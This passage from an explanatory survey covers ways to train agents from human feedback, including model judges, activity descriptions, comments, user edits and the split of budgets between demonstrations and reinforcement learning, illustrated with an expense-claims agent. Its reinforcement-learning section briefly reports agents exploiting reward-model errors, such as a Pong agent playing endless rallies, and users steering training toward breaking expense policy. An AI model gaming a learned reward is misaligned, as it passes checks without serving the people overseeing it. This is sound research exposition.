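Many developers now get their comparisons from models. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that score whole episodes, shows how much checking this can involve. Three model judges score each episode out of five, and the median becomes its score. Episodes whose scores differ by two points or more get a further review, and the researchers discard any that are still unclear. A separate judge then compares the two episodes in each pair directly, and the pair stays in the dataset only if the result agrees with the scores. Two people also judged a sample.

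Models can agree with each other and still disagree with experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better judge.

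With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The human figure is also uncertain, because it often combines different people's scores for the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the model, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model wrote very little and couldn't search the web.

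Expense claims are probably much easier to judge than research proposals, so these percentages don't apply to them. A company could measure its own percentages by having staff and a model judge the same 100 pairs of claims. If a judge is right 60 per cent of the time, the company needs about 65 independent labels per pair for a 95 per cent chance that the majority is right. If the judge is right 77 per cent of the time, it needs about nine. But asking the same model 65 times doesn't produce independent labels, because it may make the same mistake every time.

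### Mistakes that more labels don't fix

People can share a mistake too. If most employees would choose the same wrong account code for airport parking, collecting more of their votes only adds support for the wrong answer. Judges also miss faults that don't show in the material they are given. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from their robot tasks because a viewer can't see torque in a video. For the claims agent, it would make sense to have a program or clerk check the account codes and to ask the employee only about the trip.

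Other disagreements come from haste. Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs, then kept only the judgements that people felt strongly confident about. Estimated agreement rose from 53 to 68 per cent. Some of the researchers had misread a proposal the first time. But discussion takes more time per label, and the reward model learns nothing from the uncertain cases that are left out.

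Reinforcement learning can also push the agent towards the reward model's mistakes. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, which found that the true reward first rises during training and then falls as the agent keeps optimising the learned reward. Simply picking the highest-scoring attempt can produce this effect. Suppose 100 attempts are equally good and the reward model's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring attempt will score about 2.5 too high on average, or about 3.9 too high if there are 10,000 attempts. More of a high score is therefore likely to be error when the agent has searched harder for it.

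New comparisons during training can correct this, because people then see what the agent has started to do. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, the agent in the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies. For the claims agent, the company could save part of the labelling budget for later versions and stop training when people no longer prefer the new version's claims to the old one's.

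People's standards also drift when they give ratings. A clerk may give a claim four stars on Monday and the same claim three on Friday, after seeing several better ones. A comparison avoids this because the clerk judges both claims by the same standard. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. On the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied a lot, training on comparisons also worked much better than training on scores, even when the scores were exact. On Atari, neither was consistently better.

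However, comparing two claims doesn't show whether either is good enough to submit. Comparing every claim with the same reference, as Wang, Liu and Jin do, puts the answers on a common scale, and using a barely acceptable reference would also show which claims pass. If employees can reliably tell a right claim from a wrong one, asking them for a yes or no is cheaper still.

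## Learning from descriptions, edits and comments by non-expert users

From a yes or no, the agent learns whether a claim is right, but not what went wrong. An employee can usually say more. If someone asks the agent to file a hotel bill under the Lisbon trip and it files the bill under the Madrid trip, the employee may not know which clicks were wrong, but can still say "you filed the hotel bill under the Madrid trip".

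That sentence turns the failed claim into a correct example of a different task, because the agent's 30 actions would have been right if the employee had asked for the bill to go under the Madrid trip. Training therefore treats the description as the request and applies behaviour cloning to the recorded actions. The agent learns how to attach a bill to a trip that someone names. If another description has taught it which entry is the Lisbon trip, it can combine the two lessons to attach a bill to that trip.

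The agent receives no score or other signal of whether it did what the employee wanted. It improves because people describe actions in the same language they use to request them.

### How ADEL works

Nguyen and colleagues call this exchange of requests, attempts and descriptions ILIAD, for Interactive Learning from Activity Description. Their algorithm for it is ADEL, the Activity-Description Explorative Learner:

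1. The agent receives a request.
2. With probability λ, it ignores the request and follows an exploration policy, which produces plausible behaviour of any kind. Otherwise, it follows its current policy and tries to do what the request says.
3. The teacher describes what the agent did.
4. The algorithm stores the description with the attempt, then applies behaviour cloning to all the pairs so far.
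5. λ shrinks by a fixed proportion, and the next episode begins.

The exploration policy comes from Bayes' rule. The probability that behaviour e is the right answer to request d is proportional to

P(e) × P(d | e),

where P(e) is how often people want that behaviour and P(d | e) is how likely the teacher is to describe it in those words. The descriptions provide samples of the second factor, but the agent has to estimate the first. If employees mostly file hotel bills, descriptions of mileage claims are mostly wasted. At first, the exploration policy is the only guide to what people might want. Later, the agent's own attempts at real requests are a better one.

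### Two experiments with simulated teachers

Nguyen and colleagues used two experiments to rank learning from descriptions between learning from demonstrations and learning from rewards in the effort it takes the agent. In the first, an agent followed directions through photographs of real homes and succeeded if it stopped within three metres of the goal. In the second, an agent edited words on request by writing regular expressions. For example, "replace all n with c" should turn "embolden" into "emboldec".

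The imitation agents used DAgger, so each demonstration in the table is one fully corrected episode. The reinforcement learning agents received a pass/fail score after each episode.

| | Demonstrations | Descriptions | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, final success rate | 32.0% | 31.9% | 20.5% |
| Navigation, labels to reach 30% | 45,000 | 406,000 | Never reached it |
| Word editing, final success rate | 93.0% | 89.0% | 0% |
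| Word editing, labels to reach 85% | 118,000 | 573,000 | Never reached it |

Reinforcement learning failed to reach either threshold even with more than a million scores. Scores that gave credit for getting closer to the goal did no better. In word editing, the agent never learned to write a valid regular expression, so it had no successes to learn from.

The teachers were programs. If an attempt was nearly right, the program returned a request that a person had written for that behaviour. Otherwise, a network proposed several descriptions, and the program kept only those that led to a similar result when a second model followed them. Real users' descriptions would not be filtered this way, so they may be less accurate.

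The agents also started with random weights and had to learn what English words meant as well as how to act. At 50 cents each, 406,000 descriptions would cost about 200,000 dollars. A pretrained agent should need far fewer because it already understands English. But it should also need fewer demonstrations, so the ratio of descriptions to demonstrations could rise or fall.

### When descriptions are cheaper

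In navigation, the agent needed about nine times as many descriptions as demonstrations, so descriptions save money on labels only if each costs less than about a ninth as much as a demonstration. In word editing, each must cost less than about a fifth as much.

Each description also requires another run of the agent. If a demonstration costs D, a run costs c and the agent needs k descriptions for each demonstration, descriptions are cheaper when each costs less than

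(D − (k − 1) × c) / k.

Correcting every step of a claim costs $12 to $25 by the earlier estimate, and a run costs $0.27. Descriptions are then cheaper than corrections if each one costs less than a limit of $1.09 to $2.54 for k = 9, or $2.18 to $4.78 for k = 5. A description costs roughly $0.50 to $1.70, so descriptions would usually be cheaper. Corrections would be cheaper only if k is 9, correcting a claim costs close to $12 and a description costs close to $1.70.

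The ratio of nine is uncertain because the number of navigation demonstrations varied widely across five runs, with a mean of 45,000 and a standard deviation of 26,000. Within one standard deviation of that mean, the ratio ranges from 6 to 21.

Nguyen and colleagues also warn against using the label counts to compare teaching effort. A computer science student may find a regular expression easy to write, while someone with a speech or language disorder may find a description very hard to give. A company could time a few of its own staff writing both.

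### How many descriptions the theory requires

Misra and colleagues prove that descriptions alone can't make every task tractable. In their setting, the agent receives an instruction x in a context s and produces a response y, and the teacher replies with an instruction that suits y. The agent's hidden score is P(x | y, s), the probability that the teacher would describe y with x.

The hard case has two instructions, A and B, and K possible responses. The teacher describes almost every response as A half the time and as B half the time. One response is described as A slightly more often, and the agent should give that response when someone asks for A. The agent can identify it only by trying the responses repeatedly and counting the descriptions. Over T rounds, every algorithm has a regret of at least order √(KT) on some problem of this kind. The average regret per round therefore falls no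 faster than √(K / T), and the number of descriptions needed to reach a given average grows in proportion to K. With ten options at each of 30 steps, K is 10³⁰, as in the combination lock example.

In that example, the descriptions contain almost no information about the responses, and two similar responses have nothing in common. Real claims are more orderly. Misra and colleagues capture this with a *low-rank* assumption:

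P(x | y, s) = f(x) · g(y, s),

where f and g are lists of d numbers, multiplied pair by pair and added up. For a claim, g might record which trip it belongs to, which category it uses and whether it has receipts, while f links those facts to the words people use. The agent must know g in advance and learn f.

The LORIL algorithm works in rounds:

1. It fits f to all the descriptions so far.
2. For each possible response, it estimates the probability that the teacher would describe it with the requested instruction. It adds a bonus, which is larger for responses unlike those the agent has already tried.
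3. The agent gives the response with the highest total, and the teacher describes it.

Leaving out constants and smaller logarithms, LORIL's regret is of order √(T × d × log|F|), where |F| is the number of candidates for f. This no longer depends on K, so with ten features and a million candidates for f, reaching an average loss of 0.05 takes about 55,000 descriptions, however many ways there are to file a claim. But step 2 still has to compare all the responses, which is impossible with 10³⁰ of them. Misra and colleagues suggest generating a limited set of candidate responses and picking the best, but they leave testing this to later work.

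On an artificial task that satisfied the assumption, LORIL had 12.3 per cent less regret than the next-best method. On a second task, in which the agent had to pick the image that matched an instruction, the assumption didn't hold and the reduction was 4.8 per cent. Neither task was designed to make exploration difficult, so the reduction could be larger on tasks where exploration is harder.

ADEL has a guarantee of its own, for a version that collects a fresh batch of descriptions before each update. After t updates, the gap between the true P(e) and the average of the agent's estimates is at most

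(1/σ) × √(2 ln|A| / t),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and σ measures how well the descriptions distinguish them. The proof assumes that each episode has only one action, that the teacher's descriptions follow exactly the same pattern as users' requests, that the policy class contains the right policy and that each update fits the data perfectly. It limits the number of updates, not the number of descriptions.

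An agent that planned all 30 clicks from the first screen could treat the whole plan as one action, and ln|A| would be only 69. But σ is zero if two actions always receive the same descriptions. An employee who sees only the finished claim would describe it the same way whether the agent had entered the date or the amount first, so the guarantee wouldn't apply.

### Comments that explain a mistake

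A user who writes "The trip is wrong, it should be Lisbon" identifies a mistake and corrects it. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) calculate how much such details help when a task has L steps, S options at each step and only one correct sequence. They measure difficulty as roughly the largest number of consecutive attempts that could each reveal something new about the reward.

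| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty | With 30 steps and ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step was right | S^L | 10³⁰ |
| Which step was the first mistake | S × L | 300 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 30 |
| All the right steps | Constant | About 1 |

Most of the improvement comes from learning where the first mistake is, which has the same effect as the display on the combination lock. An employee can often give an approximate location by saying which field is wrong, though they can't identify the click that caused the error.

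The theory assumes the agent can tell whether a comment is consistent with a given hypothesis about the task, and knows which actions would be good if that hypothesis were true. The comments can contain random errors, but the true hypothesis must fit them, on average, at least as well as any false one. This condition fails if most employees name the same wrong account code for parking.

Xu and colleagues' algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that fits the comments so far. If one action is best under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action with the highest reward under any of them. In the practical version, a language model writes the hypotheses and scores the actions. HELiX outscored ordinary step-by-step prompting in Battleship and Minesweeper. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the agent would have to store a comment or train on it to benefit from it later.

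*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do without the comments. The model makes an attempt, receives a comment and tries again with the comment in view. *Self-distillation* then makes successful second attempts more likely when the model sees only the original request. It compares each second attempt's score with the average score of the first attempts. Comparing second attempts with each other, as GRPO does, would teach the model nothing when a comment made them all succeed. The paper's other method, *feedback modelling*, combines ordinary reinforcement learning with training the model to predict the comment.

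The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved on its first attempt, without comments.

| Task | Before training | Scores only | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

Self-distillation worked less well when the comments indicated only whether the answer was correct, so the explanations helped. But the comments came from a model with 235 billion parameters, while the learner had 8 billion. An employee's comments might be less expert. Both methods use scores as well as comments, so they also need a checker.

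### Learning from users' edits

People who need a correct result often fix the agent's work themselves, and their edits provide labels at no extra cost. If an employee changes "Madrid" to "Lisbon" before submitting a claim, the final version serves as a demonstration. The two versions form a comparison, and the number of changes works as a score.

The simplest way to use edits is to infer a written rule from them. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) tested this on a writing assistant in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, using an algorithm called CIPHER. After a user makes a substantial edit, a language model writes down the preference that best explains it, such as "bullet points, brief". For each new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones and adds the preferences inferred from them to the prompt. The model's weights stay the same, and users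 can read and change the inferred preferences.

Over 200 rounds with GPT-4 playing the user, the best versions of CIPHER needed 31 per cent less editing for summaries and 73 per cent less for e-mails than an assistant that didn't learn. Applying one preference to every summary did worse than not learning, because the simulated user wanted different styles for different kinds of document. In a small check, three people edited 20 summaries each and left 60 per cent of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77 per cent for an assistant that knew the true preferences.

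With thousands of edits, a developer can train the model itself. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to do this, using 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited e-mails from simulated users. Some of these users fixed everything they disliked, while others fixed only part of it. The table shows how much editing a user who fixed everything still had to do after training, as a fraction of the response's length.

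| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | E-mails, thorough edits | E-mails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edited version | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferring it to the original (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitating partial edits barely helped with summaries, because the model learned to produce responses that were still partly wrong. The paper's theory predicts that imitation can retain an error no matter how many edits there are, and that this error depends on how far the edits fall short of the ideal response. Preference training only needs the edited version to be better than the original, but it requires good coverage. Combining the two worked best for summaries but not for e-mails. Another option is to train several models and choose which one to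 keep based on how much users edit their responses.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used edits from users of a code-completion tool at Tencent Cloud. When a programmer moved to another part of the file, the system recorded the code left in the gap that the tool had tried to fill. A language model trimmed this to the piece the programmer had needed at the time, and filters removed passwords, personal data and faulty code. Training used 50,000 of these samples. Over five months of improvements to the system, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent overall, and from 25.0 to 37.6 per cent among users outside the company.

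Those users were professional programmers. More than 10,000 of them a day made an average of 273 requests each, so 50,000 samples are less than 2% of one day's requests. A company that files 500 claims a month would need more than eight years to collect that many. The final code was also what the tool should have written, whereas a corrected claim shows the right values but not the clicks needed to enter them. An agent that can already fill in any field it is told to could learn from the values alone.

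### Learning from ordinary conversations

Users also reveal what was wrong when they carry on a conversation. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn a user's next message into a score for every token of the previous response:

log π(token | conversation, next message) − log π(token | conversation).

Each probability also depends on the earlier tokens of the response. The method is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the user's reply in its context. If a response continues past "yes" and the user replies "I said yes or no only", the teacher gives the words after "yes" a lower probability, and training makes the model less likely to produce them.

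The researchers trained models on 14,000 conversations from a public collection, which contained about 50,000 replies. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on AlpacaEval, which compares responses, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. A 4-billion-parameter model gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but did slightly worse on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. When the researchers instead trained the smaller model to imitate the recorded responses, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9. Many of those responses came from older models, and users had often been dissatisfied with them.

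Those 14,000 conversations came from a subset chosen because the users had reacted to the responses. With the same number of randomly selected conversations, the larger model's AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7. Learning one simulated user's taste took far less data. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's responses more than 85 per cent of the time, and after 200, more than 95 per cent.

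*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to personal agents while people use them. It extracts a score from each user reply, and more detailed guidance from the smaller number that say what the agent should have done. A repeated request is also a signal, since the first answer was probably inadequate.

### Mistaken comments and missing replies

A vague description such as "it filed a claim" is true of almost every attempt, so it teaches the agent very little. A wrong description is worse because it teaches the agent to respond to an instruction with the wrong behavior.

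A description can also fit the result but not the rule that produced it. Suppose the agent always picks the first trip on the list, which today is Lisbon. The employee says "you filed it under Lisbon", and the agent learns to pick the first trip whenever someone asks for Lisbon. Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem in word editing, where "replace the last letter with c" describes the change from "embolden" to "emboldec" even if the agent followed a different rule. Their simulated teacher therefore saw the agent's rule applied to several words before describing it. An employee could similarly look at several claims with the trips in different orders.

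An agent can guard against misunderstanding a comment by testing what it seems to mean before relying on it. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) treats each requirement it extracts from a comment as a guess and drops it if later feedback contradicts it. On a film-recommendation task, the method succeeded 73 per cent of the time within 20 attempts and 86 per cent within 60. Methods that relied on prompting reached at most 42 and 48 per cent. As long as it could reliably detect contradictions, it also handled misread comments better than a method that only accumulated requirements.

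Accurate descriptions don't help if the agent never does anything close to what people want. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the exploration policy, success fell to 0 per cent in navigation and 0.2 per cent in word editing. An agent that clicks at random would collect many descriptions of opened help pages and none of a filed claim. With only the exploration policy, success was 29 per cent in navigation and 56 per cent in word editing, compared with 32 and 88 per cent for the mixture. The exploration policy can come from recordings without descriptions or from a program that generates plausible behaviour, so the claims agent could start from logs of old claims.

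Many users never reply. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations available to Kleine Buening and colleagues had no second message from the user, and their method can learn nothing from these. A user who doesn't reply may have been satisfied or may have given up. Comments also become rarer as the agent improves. If the agent gets 10 per cent of 1,000 claims wrong and a fifth of the affected employees comment, the company receives 20 comments. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the company receives four.

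A simulated user can fill some of the gaps. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a model to behave like users, then has the agent practise with it. The simulator produces a user's reactions and private thoughts, which the method turns into coaching notes on individual responses. However, the simulator lacks facts that nobody has recorded, such as whether an employee's dinner was with a client.

### Users' interests and consent

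Users sometimes want things the company doesn't. An employee who regularly changes "minibar" to "meals" teaches the agent to break the expenses policy, and each edit looks like a genuine correction. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. Even honest edits may be shortcuts. Dong and colleagues note that a programmer's final code may be a temporary compromise, which the model would learn as the right answer. For expense claims, the company could train only on edits to claims that the finance department later approved.

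Training on this material also raises questions of consent. A hotel bill shows where someone slept, and a restaurant receipt may name a client who has never heard of the agent. Dong and colleagues call for rigorously removing identifying details from recorded sessions, and Kleine Buening and colleagues say that developers need users' consent and should be open about how they use the data. Preferences stored in plain words, like CIPHER's, are easier to manage because an employee can read them and ask the company to delete one. Once training has changed the network's weights, it is much harder to tell what the agent has retained about one person's trips.

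## Dividing a budget between demonstrations, feedback and reinforcement learning

Scores and comments are cheap, but an agent that never gets near a finished claim leaves a checker with nothing to reward and people with little to comment on. The usual remedy for this *cold start* is to train the agent on a few demonstrations until some of its attempts succeed, then improve it with the cheaper signals. WARM-STAGGER likewise starts with demonstrations and then uses corrections.

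The first demonstrations save the most money. Suppose reinforcement learning needs 2,000 successful claims to learn from, each attempt costs 27 cents and each demonstration costs $15. The success rates in this table are invented.

| Demonstrations | Success rate afterwards | Cost of demonstrations | Cost of attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $0 | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| 50 | 10% | $750 | $5,400 | $6,150 |
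| 150 | 20% | $2,250 | $2,700 | $4,950 |
| 250 | 25% | $3,750 | $2,160 | $5,910 |

The last 100 demonstrations cost more than they save. In real training, the success rate would also rise during practice, making the later demonstrations worth even less.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) studies the same sequence in a model simple enough to describe with equations. A small network makes several yes-or-no decisions in each episode. In the supervised stage, it receives a label for every decision, but some labels are wrong. In the reinforcement learning stage, it learns only from episodes where every decision is right, which are rare at first.

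Reinforcement learning alone therefore starts with a long plateau, which supervised training shortens. The researchers saw the same effect in OLMo-2 1B, a small language model, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. In their equations, wrong labels make it worth moving computation from the supervised stage to reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning doesn't consistently rise or fall as the total budget grows, so a split that suits a small project may not suit a large one.

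### Splitting a fixed number of labels

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of labelled examples between demonstrations and comparisons. They tested this on four tasks: summarising forum posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and demonstrations made up 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 per cent of each. They did more than 1,000 training runs on Llama and Qwen models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They trained the models on the demonstrations first and then on the comparisons, mostly with DPO.

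Demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, the models generally did better when comparisons made up more of the data. On every task except instruction following, training on 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations worked about as well as training on 20,000 with 75%. The pattern was similar with KTO, a second preference-tuning method.

Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The researchers read 50 of the answers to find out why, and saw that the base model often replied with a single word or phrase even when told to show its working step by step. After training on 10,000 comparisons, the model showed some working but had not learned the required format, and its accuracy hardly improved. When demonstrations made up a tenth of the budget, the model learned the format and its accuracy rose sharply. Across analytical benchmarks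 such as GSM8K, spending less than 10 per cent of the budget on demonstrations before training on comparisons improved results by 15 to 20 per cent.

DPO penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point, which here was a model that gave very short answers. Weakening that penalty helped slightly, but a few demonstrations helped much more because they gave DPO a better starting point. The improvement was more gradual in instruction following, where the base model's style was already closer to what the task needed. A claims agent that already works through the form step by step might likewise gain less from its first demonstrations than the mathematics model did.

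### How prices change the split

In those results, every example is assumed to cost the same. The researchers also tested splits in mathematics and instruction following at five price ratios, from a demonstration costing ten times as much as a comparison to one costing a fifth as much. The table shows what a company could buy if it had enough money for 1,000 demonstrations and spent a quarter of it on demonstrations and the rest on comparisons.

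| Price of a demonstration to a comparison | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 250 | 7,500 |
| 5:1 | 250 | 3,750 |
| 2:1 | 250 | 1,500 |
| 1:1 | 250 | 750 |
| 1:5 | 250 | 150 |

At most prices, it was better to buy a small set of demonstrations first and then spend mainly on comparisons. Spending mainly on demonstrations was better only if the budget was small or a demonstration cost much less than a comparison.

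For the claims agent, the ratio of demonstration cost to comparison cost depends on what the judge has to look at. A 15-dollar demonstration costs about 18 times as much as an 83-cent comparison of two finished claims. If the judge instead watches two three-minute recordings, the comparison costs 5 dollars at a rate of 50 dollars an hour, and the ratio falls to 3:1.

However, the study's tasks are very different from filing claims. Each answer was a short text, and no model had to take 30 actions in a row. The preference methods learned only from recorded pairs, so the models made no new attempts at the tasks during training. GPT-4o, which wrote the mathematics data, also judged the summaries and the helpful answers. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

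### How exact the split has to be

A developer probably doesn't need to find the perfect ratio. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on the same four kinds of task with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and added GRPO, in which the model does practise. For most tasks, 55 to 75 per cent of the range of possible splits gave at least 90 per cent of the best score, and this share was usually higher for larger models. Splits that worked for a small model usually worked for a larger one too, so a developer can search for a good ratio on a small model, which costs less.

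If the best split produces an agent that gets 95 claims in 100 right, a tolerance of 10 per cent allows one that gets 85.5 right, with nearly three times as many errors. The range widens partly because 10 per cent of a higher score is a larger allowance. The analysis covers only budgets of 5,000 examples or more, because results below that were too erratic.

In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), models learned to predict the function of proteins from 20,000 examples. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77 with reinforcement learning alone, 0.95 with 20 per cent of the examples as demonstrations, and 0.92 with 40 per cent. Demonstrations alone did poorly. Any share from 20 to 40 per cent would be within the 10 per cent tolerance, but using no demonstrations would be far outside it.

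### Practising from an expert's states

Demonstrations can reduce the practice an agent needs, even if it never copies an action. Suppose a developer has a recording of an expert opening the 30-digit lock and can reset the lock to any state in the recording. The agent first practises from the state in which 29 digits are correct, and finds the last one in at most ten attempts. It then starts one digit earlier, having learned the last digit, and works back to the beginning. This takes at most 300 attempts, compared with about 10³⁰ when guessing the whole combination at once.

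*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a general result of this kind for *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the agent infers a reward from demonstrations and then trains on it. With traditional methods, the number of interactions needed can grow exponentially with the horizon. If the agent starts from the expert's states, the number grows only polynomially in each round of training. But an agent that has practised only from those states may not reach them by itself, and in the worst case its loss grows with the square of the horizon. The paper's practical method, FILTER, therefore mixes expert starts with ordinary ones. For expense claims, the expert starts could be copies of a clerk's half-finished drafts.

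*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that works on systems that can't restore a saved state. An existing policy, the guide, controls the first part of each episode before the learner takes over. A learner that explores by sometimes acting at random can need exponentially many episodes on its own, but only polynomially many if the guide reaches the important states. A clone trained on 50 claims could act as the guide and fill in most of the form, so the learner would practise the ending first.

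A third option is to keep the expert's steps in the agent's training data. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an inferred reward can wrongly assign a high value to a random branch of a huge tree of possible actions, which the agent then has to search for. Staying near the expert avoids much of this search. In four simulated robot tasks, agents learned significantly faster with the expert's steps added, and reached 90 per cent of the expert's performance in 0.7 to 1.5 million steps.

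*Hybrid RL* (2022) does something similar with stored episodes in its algorithm, Hy-Q:

1. The agent takes the actions with the highest forecast return.
2. It adds the resulting steps to a growing set of its own experience.
3. It refits the forecasts on that set and the stored data together, working backwards from the last step.

*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) shows that a combination of stored data and new trials can need fewer samples than either would need alone.

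The saving is exponential only when unaided exploration would take exponentially long. If the agent already completes one claim in ten, even perfect guidance can cut the attempts per success by at most a factor of ten. The saving also requires stored data that covers what a good policy would do.

### Why practice can get more from the same comparisons

DPO is cheaper to run than reinforcement learning against a reward model, and it seems to lose no information about preferences. The reward model contains only the preferences in the data, and the agent's new attempts add none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods produce the same policy if the reward models and policies can represent the same set of scores and training finds the exact optimum.

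In practice, training with a reward model usually works better than training directly on the human comparisons. One experiment compared the two on summaries of forum posts, using the same starting model, human comparisons and training algorithm. In the reward-model version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. This raised the win rate by 10 to 12 percentage points over direct training, and the lead stayed about the same with less human data. Nearly tripling the number of practice examples barely helped, so the number of examples alone does not explain the lead.

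Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that do well under that rule. Training the policy directly on the comparisons requires searching a much larger set. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

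They also tried two tasks in which judging should be no easier than writing. The lead shrank to about one point with two-word summaries, and disappeared when the score depended on how closely a summary matched the wording of a particular reference. A judge would need to know every reference summary to predict that score, and a writer who knew them could copy them out.

Checking an expense claim against its receipts is probably simpler than working out the 30 steps to file it, so training against a reward model may be worth the extra attempts. Much of that advantage could disappear if the correct account code depends on which employee works on which project, because the reward model would have to learn every assignment. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and these experiments cover only one kind of writing.

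### Half an hour of human driving

In self-play, copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a simulation. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, rewarded each agent with 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Agents trained this way drive competently among themselves, but they can be fast and aggressive around people. The researchers therefore cloned a policy from a little human driving, froze it and used it as an anchor during reinforcement learning:

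loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ × KL(anchor ‖ agent).

The KL term measures how much the agent's choices differ from the anchor's in the states the agent reaches, and λ sets the term's weight. The table gives results from 10,000 new scenarios in which the surrounding traffic is a replay of recorded human driving. A drive counts as completed if the agent reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

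| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Completed drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 97.6% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 37.9% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 65.4% |

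Training on half an hour of driving demonstrations and about 63 years of simulated experience cut at-fault collisions by two thirds compared with self-play alone. It took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The remaining collisions were also less severe, with the share above 15 miles an hour falling from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent.

With only ten minutes of human data, the agents completed fewer drives than they did with none. With 30 minutes, they still left the road in 1.4 per cent of drives, compared with 0.6 per cent for the unanchored agents. The 30 minutes don't include all the human input, because the maps, starting positions and destinations for self-play also came from recorded traffic. All the tests were simulations, and the replayed drivers couldn't react to the agent. In the 200 hardest scenarios, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent.

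*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) got natural driving behaviour without any human driving data, by training a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. But Cornelisse and colleagues note that this system needed nine individually tuned reward terms. The half hour of human data mainly saved engineers' time, since both systems still needed a vast amount of practice. An expense company could use an anchor in the same way if its agent learned to file correct claims in an order that no clerk could follow.

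### Robots that practise after copying

Practice costs more on real robots, so the company Physical Intelligence uses every kind of data it can collect. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, began with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned it on demonstrations of each new task. The next stage, which they call RECAP, repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, people label each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
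2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. An action that improves on the expected progress by enough counts as positive.
3. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with each action marked positive or negative. In use, the developer asks it for positive actions.

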